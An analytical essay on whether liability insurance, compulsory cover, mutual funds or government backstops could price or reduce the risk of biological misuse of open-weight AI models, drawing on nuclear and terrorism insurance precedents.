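Insurance against biological misuse of open-weight models hardly exists, and it is doubtful that anyone could price it. An insurer would have to turn a model's test result into a price, whereas a regulator with a cutoff only has to decide which side of it the model falls on. Supporters of AI insurance expect insurers to be demanding testers because they lose money if they set the price too low. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

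### What an insurer needs

Liability insurance pays the damages a policyholder owes to other people. The insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays for the few who have a loss. It needs losses that the contract can define, that the policyholder would be legally responsible for, and that do not all happen at once. It also needs an estimate of how often losses occur and how large they are.

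Some AI mistakes meet these conditions well. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* describes how Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount and a court ordered the airline to honor it. The amount was known, the airline was clearly responsible, and no other airline had to pay. A biological attack carried out using a downloaded model would not meet any of these conditions as easily.

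The first difficulty is defining the loss. Doctors might not notice an outbreak for weeks, and investigators might never agree on whether it was deliberate. Insurers also limit what they pay per event, so the payout depends on how many events there were. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Infections that appeared in fifty cities over three months would be harder to divide into events.

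Insurers also have no claims history. Martin Eling, an insurance economist, found that four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 30 to 62 percent a year (summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*). He warns against treating these figures as estimates of losses, and a rise in lawsuits over chatbots would not help insurers estimate the frequency of biological attacks. The possible size of a loss is just as uncertain. A toxin might kill a dozen people, whereas COVID-19 cost the United States roughly $20 trillion in 2026 prices, according to Trout and colleagues.

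The attacker would be most clearly responsible for an attack, but is unlikely to have money or insurance. Victims could sue the developer instead, though they would have trouble proving that its model contributed. Insurers normally settle such questions from records. Trout and colleagues want policies to require logs of a system's inputs, outputs and tool use, but someone who runs a downloaded model need not keep any logs.

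The developer may also have little reason to buy insurance. Suppose its assets are worth $500 million, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of making it liable for $10 billion. The expected damages are $10 million a year. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year, and it would not willingly pay $10 million a year for a policy. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability but that startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. A developer in a country where victims cannot collect damages has even less reason to buy insurance.

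Finally, the losses would happen at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from a single AI provider's error. An outbreak could lead to claims on life, health and business insurance, and it could also reduce the value of the investments insurers use to pay them. Planning helps to some extent. According to Trout, life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had modeled pandemics, while business interruption insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns.

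### Pricing a $10 billion policy

Consider a policy that pays $10 billion if a biological attack makes the developer liable for at least that much, and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected annual cost is the limit multiplied by the yearly probability of such a loss. If experts can agree only that the probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected loss lies between

$10 billion × 1/100,000 = $100,000

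and

$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million.

Suppose Heron's developer shows the insurer its best evidence, a score of 37 percent on laboratory troubleshooting after $1 million of tampering. The insurer still cannot tell which end of the range is closer to the truth. The score would narrow the range only if models more likely to cause an attack tended to score differently from less likely ones. To check that, the insurer would need scores and attack rates for many models, and nobody has that data.

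Splitting the probability into parts clarifies what a test can contribute. These figures are invented, but their products equal the two ends of the range.

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at a biological attack | One in ten years | One a year |
| Share of attempts that use this model | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that such an attempt causes $10 billion in damage | 1% | 5% |
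| Chance that a court holds the developer liable | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly probability of a full loss | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A benchmark can inform only the third row, and only if someone can say what chance of success corresponds to a given score. The step in a safety case that connects test scores with what people achieve could supply this link. A laboratory trial with a tampered version of the model would be the best evidence. If a trial established that the chance was 1 percent, the high estimate of the yearly probability would fall to 1 in 5,000 and the expected loss to $2 million, which would narrow the range from a hundredfold to twentyfold. That assumption is optimistic, because a trial measures success at harmless tasks, not at causing $10 billion in damage.

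Other parts of a safety case help fill in other rows. The cost of tampering helps an insurer estimate how many attackers could use the model at its most dangerous, but only if nobody shares an altered copy. A fair comparison with rival models helps predict which one an attacker would choose. It also affects the chance of liability, since the developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. No evaluation of a model can fill in the first row, which depends on what police and intelligence services know about people who want to carry out biological attacks.

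The expected loss is also only a small part of the price. If the insurer had to set aside the full $10 billion, and investors wanted 5 percent a year for putting it at risk, the capital would cost $500 million a year. Before expenses and profit, the premium would be between $500.1 million and $510 million, depending on the estimated probability of a loss. Better evidence about that probability would therefore save the developer at most 2 percent. In practice, insurers can put the same capital behind many unrelated policies, and investors who trusted the evidence might accept a lower return. Evaluations could therefore lower the price more by reducing investors' uncertainty than by lowering the estimated loss.

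Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover for catastrophic AI risks to cost about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical insurance against hacking. At 6 percent, premiums would pay for a full loss about every 17 years. Insurers presumably expect catastrophes less often than that and are charging extra because they are uncertain about the risk. Trout doubts that they would sell much more than $500 million of such cover at any price.

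Liability policies commonly run for a year, after which the insurer can raise the price or refuse to renew. A developer that loses cover for a closed model can withdraw it, but an open-weight model would remain in use uninsured. An insurer that wanted its price to influence an open-weight release would therefore have to cover the model's whole useful life at the start. If the chance of a full loss is 1 in 1,000 a year, it is about 1 percent over ten years, and the expected loss on the $10 billion policy is about $100 million. The insurer would also have to allow for better tampering methods, which could raise the yearly probability long after it had set the premium.

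### What insurers sell and exclude

Most insurers currently cover AI without having decided to. Trout and colleagues report that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", which means that it falls under older policies that never mention AI. (Their lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.)

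Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American policies, issued forms that let them do so. The definition quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* applies to any model that is trained on data and can create text, so it includes open-weight language models. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products. A lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026) that more and more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

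Some insurers want to go further. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such exclusion forms. Insurers are worried about lawsuits over defamation, invented discounts and the like, but wording this broad would also exclude claims from a biological attack that involved AI.

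A few insurers sell policies made for AI, mostly to businesses that use it.

| Type of cover | What it pays for | Would it cover catastrophic biological misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Older policies that do not mention AI | Depends on general wording | Possibly, but only up to limits far below the damage |
| General liability with the broad ISO exclusion | Harm unrelated to generative AI | No |
| AI-specific policies | Invented answers, leaked data, copyright claims and damage to reputation, up to about $50 million | Not among the harms they usually list |

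The first row is uncertain because courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. He does not list biological harm but expects insurers to exclude it wherever a mandate permits.

No insurer appears to advertise cover for catastrophic biological misuse of a model. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism. The largest AI companies can't buy billions of dollars of cover even for other kinds of liability. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that cover that large doesn't exist.

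### Standards tied to cover

Insurers can also require customers to meet a safety standard. AIUC has written one for AI agents, called AIUC-1, and sells insurance to go with it. Outside auditors check a company against the standard, and the results help determine its insurance cover. According to its website, the standard is meant to prevent harms including chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

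The requirement is much looser. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse. Read literally, this would let a company pass just by describing its guardrails. It also sets no score, tampering budget or danger level. This may be reasonable for a bank insuring a customer service agent, because the bank controls the agent and the software around it. But a certificate would reveal almost nothing about the safety of a downloadable model. A company could build a well-guarded agent on GLM-5.3 and earn a certificate, while someone else removed the refusals from another copy of the same weights.

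AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and arranges the insurance. Lenny Zeltser, a security expert quoted in Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their commissions fall if insured agents cause losses. That incentive works for frequent losses, because a lax standard would soon cost the company money, but it is weak for an event that might happen once in 1,000 years, because AIUC could collect commissions for decades before anyone discovered that the standard was too lax.

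A standard for open-weight models would have to include the tampering tests described earlier, and auditors would have to finish them before release. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test AI systems often, for example every quarter, and get usage data from the companies that run the models. An insurer could repeat the tests on an open-weight model, but nobody could supply complete usage data. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may serve one hobbyist or a million customers.

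### Whether insurers would improve safety testing

Insurers have made other dangerous technologies safer. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and came to commonly require its mark for coverage. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anesthesiologists began pooling claims records to work out safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, and that experts regard this work as a major reason. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and have adjusted premiums by up to about 40 percent based on what they found.

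Insurers have also estimated the risk of a rare catastrophe better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers were assuming serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest official estimate at the time was once in 20,000. Trout reports that the insurers' figure was closer to the later accident record. But part of any premium pays for capital and uncertainty, so the insurers may have looked accurate partly because they charged extra for what they did not know.

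The same caution could lead an insurer to demand better evaluations of open models. It might refuse to cover a release until outside teams had spent $1 million on tampering with the model, and charge more if the score was still rising when the money ran out. If fixing a weakness found by the test halved the yearly probability of a full loss, the expected loss on the $10 billion policy would fall from $10 million to $5 million a year at the high estimate, and the insurer would recover the cost of the test within months. At the low estimate, the fix would save only $50,000 a year, and recovering the cost would take 20 years. Whether the test is worth its price therefore depends on the yearly probability of a full loss, which nobody knows.

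The historical successes also had advantages missing here. The anesthesiologists had thousands of claims to study. A household toaster has the same design as the one Underwriters Laboratories tested, whereas a downloaded model may have been retrained since its test. Nuclear inspectors can return to the same plant every year and find the same operator in charge.

Insurers might instead exclude the risk, as many already do with AI in general, or set prices by guesswork. Trout discusses an argument by the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual AI developers, as they have with hacking. Insurers would probably rely on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. Trout replies that even a crude price could discourage companies from deploying AI too widely. But for open-weight models, insurers who set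 prices this way would charge a large company with a harmless model more than a tiny company with a dangerous one, and neither company would have a financial reason to run a better biology test.

Low policy limits weaken the incentive further. If an attack caused $10 billion in damage and the insurer had sold $50 million of cover, the insurer would bear half a percent of the loss and have little reason to spend $1 million on tests to prevent the rest.

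Insurance can discourage testing. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from hacking insurance that companies sometimes hide the findings of investigations because lawyers fear that victims will use them in court. A developer that found its model came close to the danger level after tampering would have the same worry, and might also face a higher premium. An insurer can reduce this problem by requiring the tests and ordering them itself, so that a customer gains nothing by staying ignorant.

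Insurers would probably improve the testing of AI systems whose failures are frequent and inexpensive. But they are more likely to exclude biological misuse of open-weight models from their policies unless a government requires them to cover it.

### Compulsory cover and pooled funds

Trout argues for making insurance compulsory but warns that a badly designed rule would achieve little. He contrasts two versions.

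| | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and users of AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | A wide range, many of them small | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Biological attacks | Insurers may exclude them | Insurers may not exclude them |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including one that the developer owns and that covers nobody else | Highly rated insurers, but not one of that kind |

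The strong rule would suit the companies with the best closed models. It could miss open-weight developers a few months behind the frontier, whose models may still be dangerous. If it included them, $2 billion of cover at a premium of 6 to 10 percent would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which a university or startup that gives its models away could not pay. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a smaller developer's activity. That would work for a company that can count its users, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

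If no insurer would sell the required policy, the rule would amount to a ban on release. Trout wants to avoid this by encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would make existing insurers cover the risk jointly. Members of a mutual would have a reason to examine each other's tests, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. But they would also be competitors, and companies with closed models might use the mutual's rules to keep open ones off the market.

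A mutual insurer for open-weight developers would take a long time to save enough to cover a large loss. Suppose ten developers each pay $10 million a year, and each developer has a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of a $10 billion loss. The fund collects $100 million a year, so, ignoring interest, it needs a century to save enough for one full payment. The chance of a loss in the first ten years, when the fund would hold at most $1 billion, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent.

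Other sources of money could fill part of the gap. Under some proposals, the rest of the industry would pay whatever the responsible company could not. Another possibility is catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if the catastrophe happens. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the market for hacking insurance. Like insurers, investors in a bond for biological attacks would want to know the probability of an attack and would lack the evidence to estimate it.

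### The nuclear precedent

Losses beyond all these funds would fall on the government, and some people in the industry have called for a US government backstop for AI liability. Nuclear power is the usual model. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. If an accident happens now, private insurers pay about the first $500 million in damages, the nuclear industry together pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

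Nuclear power in 1957 resembled AI in some respects. Insurers had hardly any accident data, the possible damage exceeded what they could pay, and the government could demand safety measures in return for its promise to cover some of the damage. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) concludes that lawmakers should clearly assign liability for AI catastrophes and make insurance compulsory, but does not claim that this could fully replace regulation.

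A nuclear reactor stays in one place under a licensed operator, and inspectors can have it shut down, whereas the developer of an open-weight model gives up control of it on release. Nuclear law also makes the operator liable whether or not it was careless, so victims don't have to search for the guilty party. If a law treated the original developers of open models the same way, a developer could be liable for an attack made possible by a drug company that had retrained its harmless model. If whoever altered the model were liable instead, victims would again have to find out who that was.

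*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) says that nuclear rules also set time limits on liability and claims, and that a similar scheme for AI would probably lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A time limit makes cover easier to price, but a model's weights may still be useful to an attacker after the limit has passed. Even after decades of experience, private insurers were not willing to cover a nuclear catastrophe on their own. Trout reports that the American nuclear insurance pool has not substantially increased its maximum cover since 1957, adjusted for inflation.

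### The terrorism precedent

Terrorism insurance is a closer parallel to biological misuse because the harm is deliberate. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Banks and aircraft owners required insurance that nobody would sell, so construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. Congress then created a federal backstop, which brought insurers back into the market.

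Insurers could repeat this mistake with AI if silent cover turned out to include a biological attack. The terrorism program would not give developers a reason to test their models. It mainly supports policies that owners buy for their own buildings and businesses, and those policies pay without proof of who supplied the attacker's tools. Trout and colleagues also call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

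A similar program for biological attacks could compensate victims even if nobody identified the model involved. The government could also encourage testing by charging developers for the backstop based on how their models perform after tampering. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of biological uplift, which no private tester could produce. Even these scores would not give the probability of an attack, so officials would have to set the charge partly by judgment. For open weights, officials would have to collect the charge before release, when a high charge could still change the developer's plans.
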